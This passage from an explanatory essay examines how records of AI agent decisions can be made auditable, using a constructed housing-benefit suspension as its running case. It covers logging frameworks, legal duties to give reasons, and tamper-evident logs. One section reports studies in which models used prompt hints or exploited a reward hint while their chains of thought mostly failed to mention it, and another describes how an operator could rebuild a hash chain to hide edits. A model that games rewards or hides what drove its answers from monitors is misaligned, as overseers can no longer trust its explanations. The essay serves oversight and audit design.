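| Policy check | Bundle revision, each fact supplied and its source, the outcome (including review) | Whether the facts are true |
| Model-graded check | The grader's model path and prompt, the material it saw, score and threshold | Whether the grader was right |
| Pre-release evaluation | Version of the test set, configuration tested, pass mark, results by type of case | Whether this case resembles the tests, and whether the live configuration is the tested one |

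For all four, the record needs the version of the checker, the threshold, the input, the outcome and any override. A score of 0.82 means little to an auditor who doesn't know whether the threshold was 0.8 or 0.9, or whether somebody lowered it the week before. The record should show an override as a failure followed by a named person's decision to go ahead, with the reason, because systems that store only the final status record an overridden failure as a pass.

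The housing suspension could pass all four kinds of check unless someone had written a check that compares the pay period with the period the agent assumed.

### Measuring how much of a run the record contains

Nian and colleagues try to make auditability measurable. They describe an audit verdict as having five parts, each of which depends on a different property of the record:

- *Action recoverability*: can the auditor establish what happened?
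- *Lifecycle coverage*: can the auditor establish the context, including retries and approvals?
- *Policy checkability*: does the record contain enough to decide whether the system complied?
- *Responsibility attribution*: can the auditor trace the action back to whoever started it?
- *Evidence integrity*: would a later change to the record be detectable?

Two numbers measure action recoverability. The *action coverage rate* is the share of relevant actions that appear in the record. *Record fidelity* is the share of necessary fields that survived for each recorded action, averaged across those actions.

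The housing run has six relevant steps: the payslip reading, the limit lookup, the recommendation, the approval, the suspension and the letter. A prompt-and-response log of the agency's own two agents contains only the reading and the recommendation, so coverage is two in six, or 33%. If the auditor needs the prompt, response, time and model version for every step, fidelity is 75%, because the log lacks the model version for the two steps it contains.

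If the agency then adds an entry containing only a time for each of the other four steps, coverage rises to 100%, but fidelity falls to about 42% because four of the six entries contain only one of the four fields. The record has improved even though its fidelity score has dropped, so an agency that published only that score could raise it by recording less.

The coverage rate is also hard to calculate in practice, because it depends on how many relevant actions took place, and a record that may be incomplete can't supply that number. Nian and colleagues recognise a similar problem with lifecycle coverage, where a missing approval phase could mean that no approval happened or that nobody recorded it. They suggest explicit markers for the start and end of each phase, but treat the question as open. The European draft standard partly addresses the problem by counting an expected change that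 doesn't occur as an event.

A run counts as auditable when its scores reach thresholds that the organisation sets. The paper gives no guidance on where to set them, so for now the scores are better for comparing two versions of a record than for certifying one.

### One missing field

The most useful part of the framework for anyone designing a record is a proposition about when a policy can be checked. Nian and colleagues consider only *structural* policies, which a machine can check, such as "this tool requires prior approval". Checking a record against such a policy gives a result of comply, violate or undecidable. Under the proposition, a policy is undecidable if it requires a field that is missing from the record of every step that could have supplied it.

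Take the policy "suspend the payment only if monthly income exceeds the limit". The auditor needs three fields:

1. the amount on the payslip;
2. the number of months it covers;
3. the limit for April.

The two steps that could supply them are the intake agent's reading and the limit lookup. Suppose the record of those steps contains the 3,000 euros and the 2,000 euros but not the number of months the payslip covered. The record then lacks a field that the policy requires, so the result is undecidable. The suspension complied with the policy if the payslip covered one month and broke it if the payslip covered two. Logging more entries of the same kind wouldn't help, because they would also lack the number of months.

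Nian and colleagues write that this "is not a deep result". It is nearly true by definition, because their proof counts a policy as decidable only when the record contains every required field. In practice, an auditor can sometimes decide whether a policy was followed even when a field is missing. If the payslip had been for 1,500 euros, the suspension would have broken the rule whatever period the payslip covered.

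A complete set of fields doesn't guarantee a correct verdict. If the intake agent had filled in "months covered: 1", the policy would have become decidable, but the verdict would have been "comply", which is wrong. That is a strong reason to keep the payslip itself as well as the fields an agent extracted from it.

The proposition is still useful as a design method. Before the system goes live, the agency can write down the policies it expects to answer for, list the fields each one requires, and compare the list with its log. If three of its ten policies depend on the pay period and the log omits it, adding that field raises the share of decidable policies from 70% to 100%. The method doesn't extend to policies that require judgement, such as a ban on disclosing anything that could identify a customer. Nian and colleagues leave those as an open problem.

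### How good the evidence is

Nian and colleagues cite a scan of six open-source agent projects as evidence that current systems fall short. The projects include the coding agents OpenHands and SWE-agent and a 2023 simulation of human behaviour. The scan produced 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. Nearly two thirds concerned tools that accept a model's output without checking it.

These findings are a proxy, as the paper acknowledges, because the scanner looked for insecure code and didn't measure what the projects record. Nian and colleagues reason that a system without basic security is unlikely to produce trustworthy evidence. That is plausible where an attacker could run code and alter the logs, but less convincing for unchecked tool inputs in general, because a system can accept a dangerous input and still record it perfectly.

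It is also unclear how many of the 617 findings are real weaknesses. Zhang, Nian and Zhao, who also co-wrote *Auditable Agents*, introduced the scanner in *Agent Audit* (2026). On their own benchmark of 22 samples, it found 40 of 42 known vulnerabilities and raised 6 false alarms. It did much worse on OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, where an automatic review marked 615 of 680 findings as likely false positives, mostly because the scanner had flagged permissions that OpenClaw gives its extensions on purpose. Nian and colleagues report no comparable review for the 617.

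In *AgentLens*, a separate team (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared scanners by whether a suspected weakness could be triggered in a running agent. On the agent platform LangFlow, the team's own tool found 11 such vulnerabilities and Agent Audit found none. This team also had a tool to promote, but the result is a good reason to treat the 617 as unconfirmed.

The evidence on overhead is more direct. Aegis is a layer that intercepts each tool call before it runs, checks it against policy, and allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. It records the tool's name, the full arguments, the output, the time and the policy decision. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. This is negligible when the model itself takes a second or more to respond. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set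 and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls.

Two of Aegis's three authors also wrote *Auditable Agents*, and Nian and colleagues acknowledge that independent replication would strengthen the case. The figure also covers only delay. It leaves out storage, staff time and the hours a held action waits for a reviewer, which are probably larger burdens for a benefits agency. Still, an independent test is unlikely to find a delay large enough to matter for a housing payment.

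A more serious limitation for the housing case is that Aegis monitors only tool calls. It would produce a good record of the suspension and the letter, which are both tool calls. But it could miss the intake agent's misreading, which was passed to another agent as text, so the agency would still have to log the payslip and the intake agent's prompt and response separately.

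## The view that the record must give reasons a person can challenge

Even if the agency logs all of this and an auditor can trace the 3,000 euros from the payslip to the suspension, the claimant still needs to know why her payment stopped and where to send an objection. The reason needs to be short enough for her to check against her own papers. People who hold this view would design the record around her needs. Their model is administrative law, where courts have long had to work out what a public body must be able to show about its own decisions.

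### Grounds given at the time

In the United States, the usual starting point is the Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). The managers of a utility holding company had bought its preferred shares while the Commission was considering their plans to reorganise the business. The Commission found no fraud, but it approved a plan that would repay the managers only their purchase price plus 4% interest, while other holders of the same shares would receive stock in the new company. It based this on rules it believed the courts had already established for people in positions of trust. The Supreme Court found that they had established no such rule for managers who simply buy shares.

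The Commission also argued that its long experience of reorganisations justified a strict approach. That may have been a good argument, but the Commission hadn't relied on it when it made the order. The Court held that an order must stand on the grounds "upon which the record discloses that its action was based". Appeal courts will uphold a lower court's right result even if it rests on a wrong reason, because they can supply the right reason themselves. They can't do that for an agency when the missing reason is a judgement that the legislature left to the agency.

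The U.S. Supreme Court applied the rule again in 2020, in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California*. In September 2017 the department's acting head, Elaine Duke, had ended DACA, a programme that let people who came to the country as children stay and work. Her only reason was that the programme was unlawful. Nine months later her successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, issued a memorandum that added reasons, including that the programme was at least legally doubtful and that it was important to send a message of robust enforcement. The Court disregarded the added reasons. An agency whose explanation falls short can either explain its original reasons more fully or make a new decision for new reasons, following the required procedure.

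Justice Brett Kavanaugh thought this an empty formality and would have applied the rule only to arguments that lawyers make in court. The majority replied that "the problem is the timing, not the speaker". People can respond properly to a decision only if they know its grounds, and they have more cause to trust grounds that nobody wrote with a lawsuit in mind. When reasons come late, the courts and the parties also have to respond to grounds that keep changing.

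Suppose the housing claimant proves that she earns 1,500 euros a month, and the agency replies that she also missed the deadline for a form. Under the American rule, the agency could defend the suspension only on the basis of her income. It could explain in more detail how it got 3,000 euros from the payslip, but it would have to make a new decision to rely on the missed deadline. The rule doesn't guarantee her a better result. After the 1943 judgment, the Commission reached the same conclusion based on its own reasoning, and the Court upheld it in 1947.

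The rule binds public agencies in the United States, but it is also a good design principle for anyone who keeps decision records. The record should already contain the reason when the payment stops, and anything added later should carry its own date and author.

Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union and Article 41 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights impose a general duty to state reasons on the EU's own institutions. A national benefits agency would look mainly to its national law. Brandes quotes the leading judgment on the EU duty, *Sytraval* (1998), under which a statement must disclose the institution's reasoning "in a clear and unequivocal fashion". A missing or inadequate statement is a procedural defect, even if the decision was lawful in substance. Brandes also cites an especially practical Australian rule. Where an Act requires written reasons, they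 must set out the findings on material questions of fact and refer to the evidence for them. In the housing case, the record would put the finding (monthly income of 3,000 euros) next to its evidence (the payslip), which would be enough for the claimant to spot the mistake.

### How the decision arose and why it stood

An account of how a decision was made differs from the reasons that justify it. Jennifer Cobbe, a scholar of law and technology, draws this distinction for English law in work that Brandes summarises. In the housing case, the account covers the steps from the payslip reading to the caseworker's approval, while the reason for the decision is that the claimant's monthly income exceeds 2,000 euros.

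A trace shows how a decision was made, sometimes in enormous detail, but it may contain no reason for the decision. If the caseworker clicked "approve" and typed nothing, the trace shows the click but not the reason for it. Given only a reason, the claimant would know that the agency thinks she earns too much, but not that the figure came from software that read her payslip, so she might waste weeks asking her employer for a correction. Cobbe also warns that public bodies may offer justifications after the event, and that officials may need a way to show they did not simply adopt a system's output.

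In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (2021), Cobbe, Lee and Singh set out a method for deciding which records to keep. They divide an automated decision process into commissioning, model building, decision-making and investigation, and ask at each stage which records would help someone review the decisions or the whole process. As Brandes describes the method, the records should be relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to the people who will use them.

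The early stages matter in the housing case. If the agency's specification for the intake agent never mentioned payslips that cover several months, the fault lies partly with whoever wrote the specification, and no record of one suspension would reveal that. The method's weakness is that it leaves most of the choices to the organisation. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* sensibly says that the right records depend on the system, the domain and the purpose, but it gives no list of fields that an agency could use to draft a form.

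### Two European rights to an explanation

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when software alone makes a decision with serious effects on them. In the leading case, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a phone operator had refused a customer a contract for 10 euros a month because a credit firm's automated assessment rated her not creditworthy. The firm told her that it had weighted certain social and demographic data equally, and the information it gave her suggested that her credit was very good. It claimed that trade secrecy excused it from saying more.

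The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. The explanation is meant to let people give their view of an automated decision and contest it, which they can't do without understanding the reasons. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough for that purpose, so an agency could not meet this duty by handing the claimant the complete trace that supporters of reconstruction want to keep.

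One explanation the Court suggested for credit profiles is to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. In the housing case, the agency could do this in one sentence: "If your monthly income had been 2,000 euros or less, your payment would have continued." The claimant, who earns 1,500, would know at once that the agency had the wrong figure. She could then ask for that figure under the general right of access to personal data, which the Court distinguished from the right to an explanation.

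An expert in the Austrian proceedings had wanted the firm to disclose much more, including the formula, the value it gave the customer for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could test the explanation. The Court did not require the firm to disclose all of this to her. If a firm believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed material to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. Austrian law had, as a general rule, denied access that would compromise a trade secret, and the Court found this incompatible with the GDPR.

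This GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing, so it may not apply to the housing suspension, which a caseworker approved. But in *SCHUFA* (2023), the same court treated a credit score as an automated decision in its own right when the firm that receives it draws strongly on it. The right might therefore still apply if the caseworker nearly always accepts the recommendation.

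The AI Act avoids that difficulty because its right to an explanation applies even when a person makes the final decision. *Article 86*, in the European Commission's current copy, covers decisions that a deployer makes "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then give that person a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right covers almost all the uses in Annex III, including public benefits. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, and other laws can create exceptions.

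Article 86 doesn't mention challenging the decision or require the deployer to tell people where to appeal. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation that campaigned for the right, argues that explanations under the article must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. A court could well agree, because the reasoning about purpose in the Austrian case is easy to apply here, but the wording can also be read to allow a less thorough explanation.

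It is also unclear whether anyone can use the right yet. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*, the Act has generally applied since 2 August 2026, and the July amendment did not postpone Article 86. But it did postpone the rules that classify a system as high-risk, which start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. Until then, an agency could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain.

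### Four uses and ten questions

Brandes turns these legal ideas into a test for a single record. He calls a record *sufficient* if it is true and also lets someone who sees nothing else, apart from the items it cites, do four things:

- explain why the decision came out as it did;
- bound it, meaning tell how far anyone may rely on it;
- re-derive it, or see exactly why that isn't possible;
- challenge it.

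He derives ten questions from these uses by removing one answer at a time and checking which use fails without it. For example, if the housing record omits what the suspension leaves undecided, a fraud officer might read "income above the limit" as a finding that the claimant lied. The table answers the ten questions as the agency could have on the day, before anyone knew about the mistake.

| Question | Answer for the housing suspension |
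|---|---|
| Who asserted what? | The decision agent asserted that the claimant's income was above the limit and recommended suspension from April |
| Why did the matter need a decision? | Nobody noted any doubt, and nobody checked which period the payslip covers |
| On what material? | The payslip, which the intake agent read as 3,000 euros for one month; the limit of 2,000 euros from the contractor |
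| Who or what decided? | A named caseworker, on the decision agent's recommendation |
| Under which rule, and how did it apply? | Suspend if monthly income exceeds the limit for April; 3,000 is more than 2,000 |
| What status resulted, where and for how long? | Suspension of this housing payment from April until the next income review |
| What does the decision not establish? | That the claimant misreported her income, owes money or has lost any other benefit |
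| What must stay true for it to hold? | Her monthly income stays above the limit, and the limit doesn't change |
| Can anyone work through it again? | The comparison, yes; the intake agent might read the payslip differently, and the caseworker's judgement isn't repeatable |
| Where and on what grounds can she challenge it? | At the appeals office, with its address and deadline, on the ground that the income, its period or the limit is wrong |

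An agency can fill in this table in good faith and still expose its own error. The entry on material gives "3,000 euros for one month" but cites a payslip that shows two months. The answer about doubt is awkward to write, but it is useful because the agency has to admit that it didn't check the period.

Brandes separates four properties that people easily confuse when they call a record good:

- *Conformance* is what a general-purpose program can check, such as whether the required fields exist, contain something and agree with each other.
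- *Adequacy* means that the answers are specific enough for the four uses, which only a reader can judge.
- *Fidelity* means that the record is true to the decision: these people decided, on this material, under this rule, at this time.
- *Merits* concern whether the decision was right.

Sufficiency consists of adequacy and fidelity. The housing record can therefore be sufficient even though the suspension was wrong, because it accurately shows that the agency treated 3,000 euros as one month's income. If the agency later rewrote the entry to describe a careful check of the pay period, the record would probably look better but would lose its fidelity.

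Brandes constructed an example about a clinical-trial registry to show that a good record of a bad decision has value. In the example, a system flagged a change to a trial's planned outcome as "material" under a rule for changes made after enrolment began. The evidence listed in the record gave an enrolment start date later than the change, so the rule didn't apply. A program that only compares fields would find nothing wrong, but a reader who applied the rule to the evidence would get a different answer and would find in the record where to send an objection.

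### What happened when he tested records

The questions map onto a *schema*, a machine-readable template for decision records, that Brandes had written earlier. He made 164 variants of three synthetic records, giving each variant one defect. Validation against the schema rejected all 51 variants from which he had deleted a required property. It accepted the other 113, in which he had emptied a field that answers one of the questions, removed a field that the subject area requires, or broken a link between fields.

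As he points out, the 51 in 164 reflects the mix of defects he chose, so it doesn't estimate how many real defects a schema would catch. The schema requires properties to exist but hardly restricts their content, and he built the other defects to stay within what it allows, so it was bound to miss them. He also wrote the three further checks that caught them.

Two other findings have more weight, because a single example is enough to prove each. The schema accepted a record that the format's inventor had stripped of its claim, rule, scope and route of challenge. The further checks reject that record, but they accepted the five example records he had distributed with the schema, which also turned out to be inadequate. Their sections on how to challenge a decision used identical text for a labelling dispute and a decision about admitting software. A busy benefits office will surely use boilerplate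 too, since the inventor did so in his own examples.

He then tried the questions on a format other people had designed. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to give users a statement of reasons when they remove content or restrict an account, and platforms also send a version to a public database. The database's schema of 35 attributes fully covers four of the ten questions: the material, who decided, the rule, and the resulting status. It partly covers two more: what somebody asserted and what the decision doesn't establish. It doesn't cover why the matter was unsettled, what the restriction depends on, whether anyone can re-derive it, or how to challenge it. Omitting how to challenge the restriction doesn't necessarily breach the Act, which requires that information in the separate statement to the user.

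Real entries were worse than you would expect from the schema. Brandes drew 25 statements from 25 platforms, and he had expected most platforms to properly use the field for why the content falls under the rule. In 18 of the 25, no free text explained why the item broke the rule. Under a stricter reading that he adopted during the coding, the number was 24. The one statement that passed under both readings concerned a browser extension that requested two named permissions it didn't use. Another platform had entered "VIDE", French for "empty", in the required field for the facts.

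A language model graded the 25 statements and he checked its grades, but no independent human coder graded them. The database holds more than 4.7 billion statements, and 23 of the 25 come from a single day. The sample can't be used to estimate a rate for platforms in general, though the gap between having a field and using it is wide enough that a better sample would probably show it too.

If the housing agency's form just has a box for reasons, it will attract entries like "income exceeds limit", which restate the rule. It would be better for the agency to require that each reason include the figure, the period and the source document. The agency could also show draft letters to someone who doesn't know the cases and ask which document would prove each letter wrong. Brandes ran no such study with readers, so his claim that the ten answers help people challenge decisions is plausible but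 rests on argument alone.

More explicit records also give staff more to alter. In a survey of 100 practitioners by Chappidi and colleagues, which he cites, most of those who had seen record-keeping change their organisation thought the change was positive. But some described colleagues adjusting the timing or content of records, and in one account, staff altered records in bulk before an audit and changed them back afterwards.

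### Whether a model's own reasoning can be the reason

The decision agent may well produce reasons unprompted. Many models write a *chain of thought*, a passage of working before the answer, and most will explain an answer on request. The caseworker could save time by copying that text into the box for reasons.

The legal difficulty is that the reasons that count are those of whoever had the authority to decide, which in the housing case was the caseworker. If the caseworker read the agent's explanation and agreed with it, the explanation can become the agency's reason, but the record should show that somebody adopted it. Brandes files a model's output under evidence and requires a separate entry for who adopted it and under which rule. His schema has no category for model output, so he had to record one such output as a "system event", and he recommends adding the category in a later version.

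The text may also give a misleading picture of how the model reached its answer. Researchers call a chain of thought *faithful* when it reflects what led to the output. Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint in the prompt, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer. When the hint made a model switch to the hinted answer, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so an explanation that looks thorough may still be unfaithful.

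In another experiment, researchers trained a model in settings where a hint pointed to a wrong answer that earned a reward. The model learned to exploit the hint in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six settings it mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Something similar could happen in the housing case. Suppose the claimant's file contains an old note that a caseworker suspected her of hiding income. The note might lead the intake agent to read 3,000 euros as one month's pay, while the agent's chain of thought mentioned only the figure on the payslip. A caseworker who copied that chain of thought into the record would give a plausible reason but omit the note, which had influenced the agent most.

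Later work was more encouraging about some kinds of task. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, repeated the hint experiments with hints that a model could use only by working through them. The chains of thought then nearly always showed that the model had used the hint. *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), by Guan and colleagues at OpenAI, found that a monitor reading the chains of thought of most leading models could detect the behaviour being tested fairly well, though not perfectly. Reading one number off a payslip takes very little reasoning, so the housing mistake is probably closer to Anthropic's easy hints than to METR's hard ones.

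The percentages in the Anthropic study come from models from early 2025 and shouldn't be applied to newer ones. The method is easier to reuse: an agency could add a suspicious note to half of its test files, see whether the model's readings change, and check whether its text mentions the note.

The chain of thought can still give an auditor a lead, even if it doesn't faithfully describe the computation. If the intake agent had written "the slip covers February and March, so I will use the total", an auditor could quickly find the mistake and confirm it from the payslip. An omission is much weaker evidence, because the old note could have had an effect even if the chain of thought doesn't mention it.

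The record should therefore label such text as model output, identify the model that wrote it, and show whether it came before the answer or in reply to a later question. The timing matters, as an American court would recognise, because a model asked in May why it recommended a suspension in March writes new text, possibly with the claimant's complaint already in its prompt.

The claimant's letter doesn't need to include the model's account. If the letter reads "We stopped your payment because we read your payslip as 3,000 euros for one month, and the limit is 2,000", she can disprove that ground with the payslip, whatever happened inside the model.

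## The view that the record must not rest on the operator's word

The claimant can disprove the reason given in her letter, but she can't tell whether the agency had that reason when it stopped the payment or came up with it after she complained, because the agency wrote both the letter and the record behind it. An organisation under audit usually writes its own log, stores it, and chooses which parts to hand over. It could log a recommendation but omit the warning that came before it, edit an entry in the months before anyone asks for it, or give the auditor the payment system's log but not the intake agent's.

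An honest agency can end up with the same gaps, because storage migrations lose files and clean-up jobs delete entries that nobody marked for keeping. An outsider who finds a gap can't tell an accident from a cover-up, so the honest agency can't use its own log to prove it did nothing wrong.

Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, describe the problem as one of *non-repudiation*, meaning that the party behind a record can't credibly deny it later. They accept that an agent's records of itself can be useful to its own engineers, but say that such an agent "cannot, by itself, deliver non-repudiation to a third party".

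People who hold this view want any later change to the log to be detectable, and cryptography works well for this. They also want someone other than the operator to record the same actions, which cryptography can't do.

### A chain of three entries

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a text. Altering a single character changes the fingerprint completely, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same one. In a *hash chain*, every new entry contains the fingerprint of the entry before it. The housing run might produce the chain below, where the fingerprints are invented and much shorter than real ones.

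| Entry | Text | Fingerprint of the previous entry | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intake agent read the payslip as 3,000 euros for one month | none | 7c1a |
| 2 | Decision agent recommended suspension from April | 7c1a | b430 |
| 3 | Caseworker approved the suspension | b430 | 52e9 |

The software computes b430 from the whole of entry 2, including the copied 7c1a, so b430 depends on entry 1 as well. In the same way, 52e9 depends on all three entries.

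Suppose the claimant complains in May, and somebody at the agency changes entry 1 to "3,000 euros, period unclear, caseworker to check", which would shift the blame to the caseworker. An auditor recomputes the fingerprints. Entry 1 now gives e80d, but entry 2 still contains 7c1a, so the auditor knows that somebody has changed the record. The auditor can't tell from the chain what the original text was or who changed it. The last entry has less protection, because no later entry contains its fingerprint. If somebody deleted entry 3, the other two would still match.

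The person who changed entry 1 could also rebuild the chain. They would write e80d into entry 2, compute a new fingerprint for entry 2, write that into entry 3, and compute a new final fingerprint, say a3b8. Every link would then match. A computer can do this quickly even for a long log, so a hash chain alone protects a log only from people who can't rewrite all of it, and the operator usually can.

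A signer creates a *digital signature* with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this text. If the agency signs its entries, an intruder without the key can't forge them. But the agency could sign the rebuilt chain with the same key, and the new signatures would be as valid as the old ones.

The agency can rule this out with a *checkpoint*. On the evening of the run, it sends the latest fingerprint, 52e9, to somebody it doesn't control, such as a public audit office, which notes the date. The office receives no information about the claimant. In May, the auditor compares the checkpoint with the agency's chain, which now ends in a3b8 instead of 52e9. The checkpoint would also show if the last entry had been deleted, because a chain that stops at entry 2 ends in b430.

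Checkpoints still allow some cheating. An agency that sends one every night can edit that day's entries before sending it. It could also keep two versions of the chain and send a different fingerprint to each outside party. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose dealing with the second problem through a *transparency log*, an append-only register that issues a receipt for each record and shows every reader the same history. They suggest that organisations worried about someone compromising the register too use several and compare them.

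None of this helps with an event that was never logged. Suppose a check on the pay period had raised a warning, a supervisor had dismissed it, and the software had recorded neither. The chain would still have three entries, and its fingerprints, signatures and checkpoint would all match. The log would have integrity, because nobody had altered an entry, but it would be incomplete, and an auditor with only the log could not tell.

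Zhao cites a preprint by Dai and colleagues that tested this on the software that runs an agent. They injected 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that the software kept about itself. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28. The chain's failure is unsurprising, since it protects whatever the software writes, accurate or not. The outside log's result is encouraging, but such a log can catch only events that reach it, so it could still miss some in a live system.

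### Four levels of integrity

Nian and colleagues grade how well a record is protected on a scale from 0 to 3. The last column applies their levels to the housing record.

| Level | What protects the entries | Who could still change the record unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| 0: none | Nothing | Anyone who can write to the database |
| 1: append-only | The store doesn't let users delete or reorder entries, but no cryptography ties the entries together | Whoever can override the store's rules |
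| 2: hash-chained | Each entry contains the fingerprint of the previous one | Anyone who can rebuild the whole chain |
| 3: signed | Entries or batches carry digital signatures | Anyone who can rebuild the chain and also has the signing key |

Nian and colleagues treat integrity as the foundation of a good audit, because a record of every action and approval is worth little if somebody could have rewritten it. Only two of the existing approaches they surveyed offered tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records.

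The scale works well for telling an ordinary database from a protected log, but it has no level for an outside checkpoint, which matters most when the operator is the suspect. An agency that signs everything with its own key and sends nothing outside is at level 3, although it could rewrite its history far more easily than a level 2 agency that chains its entries and sends a fingerprint to the audit office every night. A buyer who asks for "level 3" should therefore also ask who holds the key and whether anyone outside has a dated fingerprint.

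### Claims an auditor can check

Zhao begins with what the operator claims about its agent and works back to the records. "A person approves every external email" sounds clear, but an auditor can't check it, because it doesn't name a policy, a period or a record. Under Zhao's definition, a claim is auditable when it specifies four things before anyone reaches a verdict:

- the policy and its version;
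- the actions and the period covered;
- the required records, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each one;
- the rule for deciding.

The definition draws on professional assurance, where a practitioner checks before accepting an engagement whether suitable criteria exist and whether the evidence can be obtained. Fixing the period in advance also stops an operator from looking through its logs first and then making a claim about its best month.

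In Zhao's constructed email case, version 3 of policy P-7 applies to every email with an attachment sent outside the firm. Each email must fall within a grant that names the recipient and the attachment's fingerprint, and a signed-in person must have approved that grant before the agent sent the email. The claim is that all such emails in March 2026 complied.

As Zhao acknowledges, this claim is narrower than the firm's original statement. It leaves out emails without attachments, so it would not cover an agent that pasted a confidential document into the body of an email. It also allows one approval to cover a batch of documents for the same recipient. A firm can still choose a claim that suits it, but a buyer who reads the claim can see what the firm left out.

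The auditor can reach one of three verdicts. The claim is *contradicted* if the records establish that at least one action in scope broke the policy. If the breach is that something is missing, such as a grant, the record that should contain it must be complete for the relevant period. The claim is *supported* if there is evidence that the records captured every action in scope and that each action complied. In all other cases the claim is *undecidable*, and the auditor names the missing record.

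### Three conditions and their proofs

Zhao sets out three conditions that agents add to ordinary audit practice, and proves that a claim can't be supported without them. The proofs use a simple model in which the audited party (the agent and the team that runs it) may leave actions out of its log but never records an action it didn't take. Independent writers, such as a mail gateway that other people run, accurately record whatever passes through them, and the audited party can't alter their records. A decision rule is *sound* if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false.

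The proofs all depend on the observation that two possible histories of March that would leave identical records give a rule the same evidence. If the claim is true in one history and false in the other, a sound rule therefore has to return "undecidable".

*Coverage* means having evidence that rules out an unrecorded violation, and the usual way to get it is a record that the agent doesn't write. If the agent's log is the only record, a history in which every email had a grant can leave the same log as one in which the agent also sent an email without a grant and didn't log it. The claim that every email had a grant is false in the second history, so no sound rule can return "supported" from the agent's log alone, however detailed it is. If a mail gateway also recorded every email, its records would differ between the two histories.

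The housing agency could get this evidence by matching its log with the payment system's in both directions. If its log contained 400 suspensions in March and the payment system's contained 403, the auditor would ask about the other three, which staff may have made by hand.

*Authorization* has to cover the action's arguments, which are the values that determine its effect, such as the recipient of an email. Suppose a person approved an email, but only the agent's log contains the approval. The log could be identical if nobody had approved the email, so an auditor can't tell the two cases apart. The same problem arises when an independent server records an approval but leaves out a value that the policy requires. A grant that reads only "suspend housing payment" would fit any claimant and any month, so it couldn't show that the caseworker approved this suspension.

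Evidence of a log's completeness must be separate from evidence of its integrity. If the agent leaves an email out of its log, the signed entries and any checkpoint computed from them are the same as if the email had never existed. Better signatures on the agent's own entries therefore can't change a claim of completeness from "undecidable" to "supported".

A firm's marketing claim that every agent action was authorized is much easier to contradict than to confirm. One email that the agent certainly sent, together with a complete grant log that contains no matching grant, is enough to disprove it, even if half the other records are missing.

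Zhao says that the conditions are necessary but not sufficient. For example, a gateway that the agent can bypass wouldn't establish coverage. The proofs are short and follow almost directly from the definitions, but the assumptions deserve more scrutiny. It is reasonable to assume that a firm won't invent emails that break its own policy. But if the housing agency claimed that its intake agent checks the period of every payslip, it would have a motive to log checks that never ran, and no mail gateway or payment system would expose the false entries.

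Who counts as independent also matters. In the email case, the authorization server and the mail gateway both belong to the firm, whose identity team and IT department export the logs. Those two groups are independent of the agent and the team that runs it, but a director over all three could still arrange for the records to agree. Kühlewind and Birkholz concede that their architecture doesn't solve collusion across all the roles or an outside service's refusal to record what happened.

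In the housing case, there is better evidence for the suspension itself because it is held outside the agency. The claimant's bank has a record of the payments that arrived and can show that April's didn't, and the claimant has the letter.

### The email case through five states

Zhao follows the March claim as the auditor receives different evidence. At first the auditor has only the configuration, which allows the agent to email any domain and includes an approval step. The claim is undecidable, because a configuration shows what the agent could do but contains no emails.

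All three logs are consistent for the next email. The authorization server logged the approval at 10:02:11, and the gateway, which computed the attachment's fingerprint itself, logged the delivery at 10:02:15. This email complied with P-7, but to support the claim, the auditor would have to match every other March delivery too.

The email with only a chat-window confirmation and no grant is enough to contradict the whole March claim. But Zhao acknowledges that the interface logged a confirmation under a user's account, and that this user may well have intended to send the email.

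For the next email, the agent's log records no grant and lacks the identifier that links entries across the logs. The server's log for that hour was lost in a storage migration. A grant may have existed, so the verdict for this email is undecidable rather than a violation. Zhao would report the lost log as a separate failure of record-keeping.

That is fair to the firm, but it creates a bad incentive. A firm that loses a log gets "undecidable" where a complete log might have led to "contradicted". Zhao asks who should bear the uncertainty when a record lacks the evidence to settle a claim, and leaves the question to the reader. In the housing case, the agency should probably bear it, because the agency could have kept the log and the claimant couldn't. A regulator or a contract would need to establish this in advance.

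In the last state, the agent's log is hash-chained and signed, and every check succeeds. The log lists three emails with attachments, but the email gateway recorded four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that bypassed its log, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the account. The auditor can't attribute the email without another record, such as one showing which program connected to the gateway. Nobody outside the firm holds a checkpoint, so somebody could also have rebuilt the chain without the fourth email.

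The case is a teaching example. Zhao did not run an agent or test the method, but does describe a suitable test, in which researchers would plant known violations, delete some of the records, re-sign a trimmed log, and count how often auditors reach the right verdict.

### What the current drafts require

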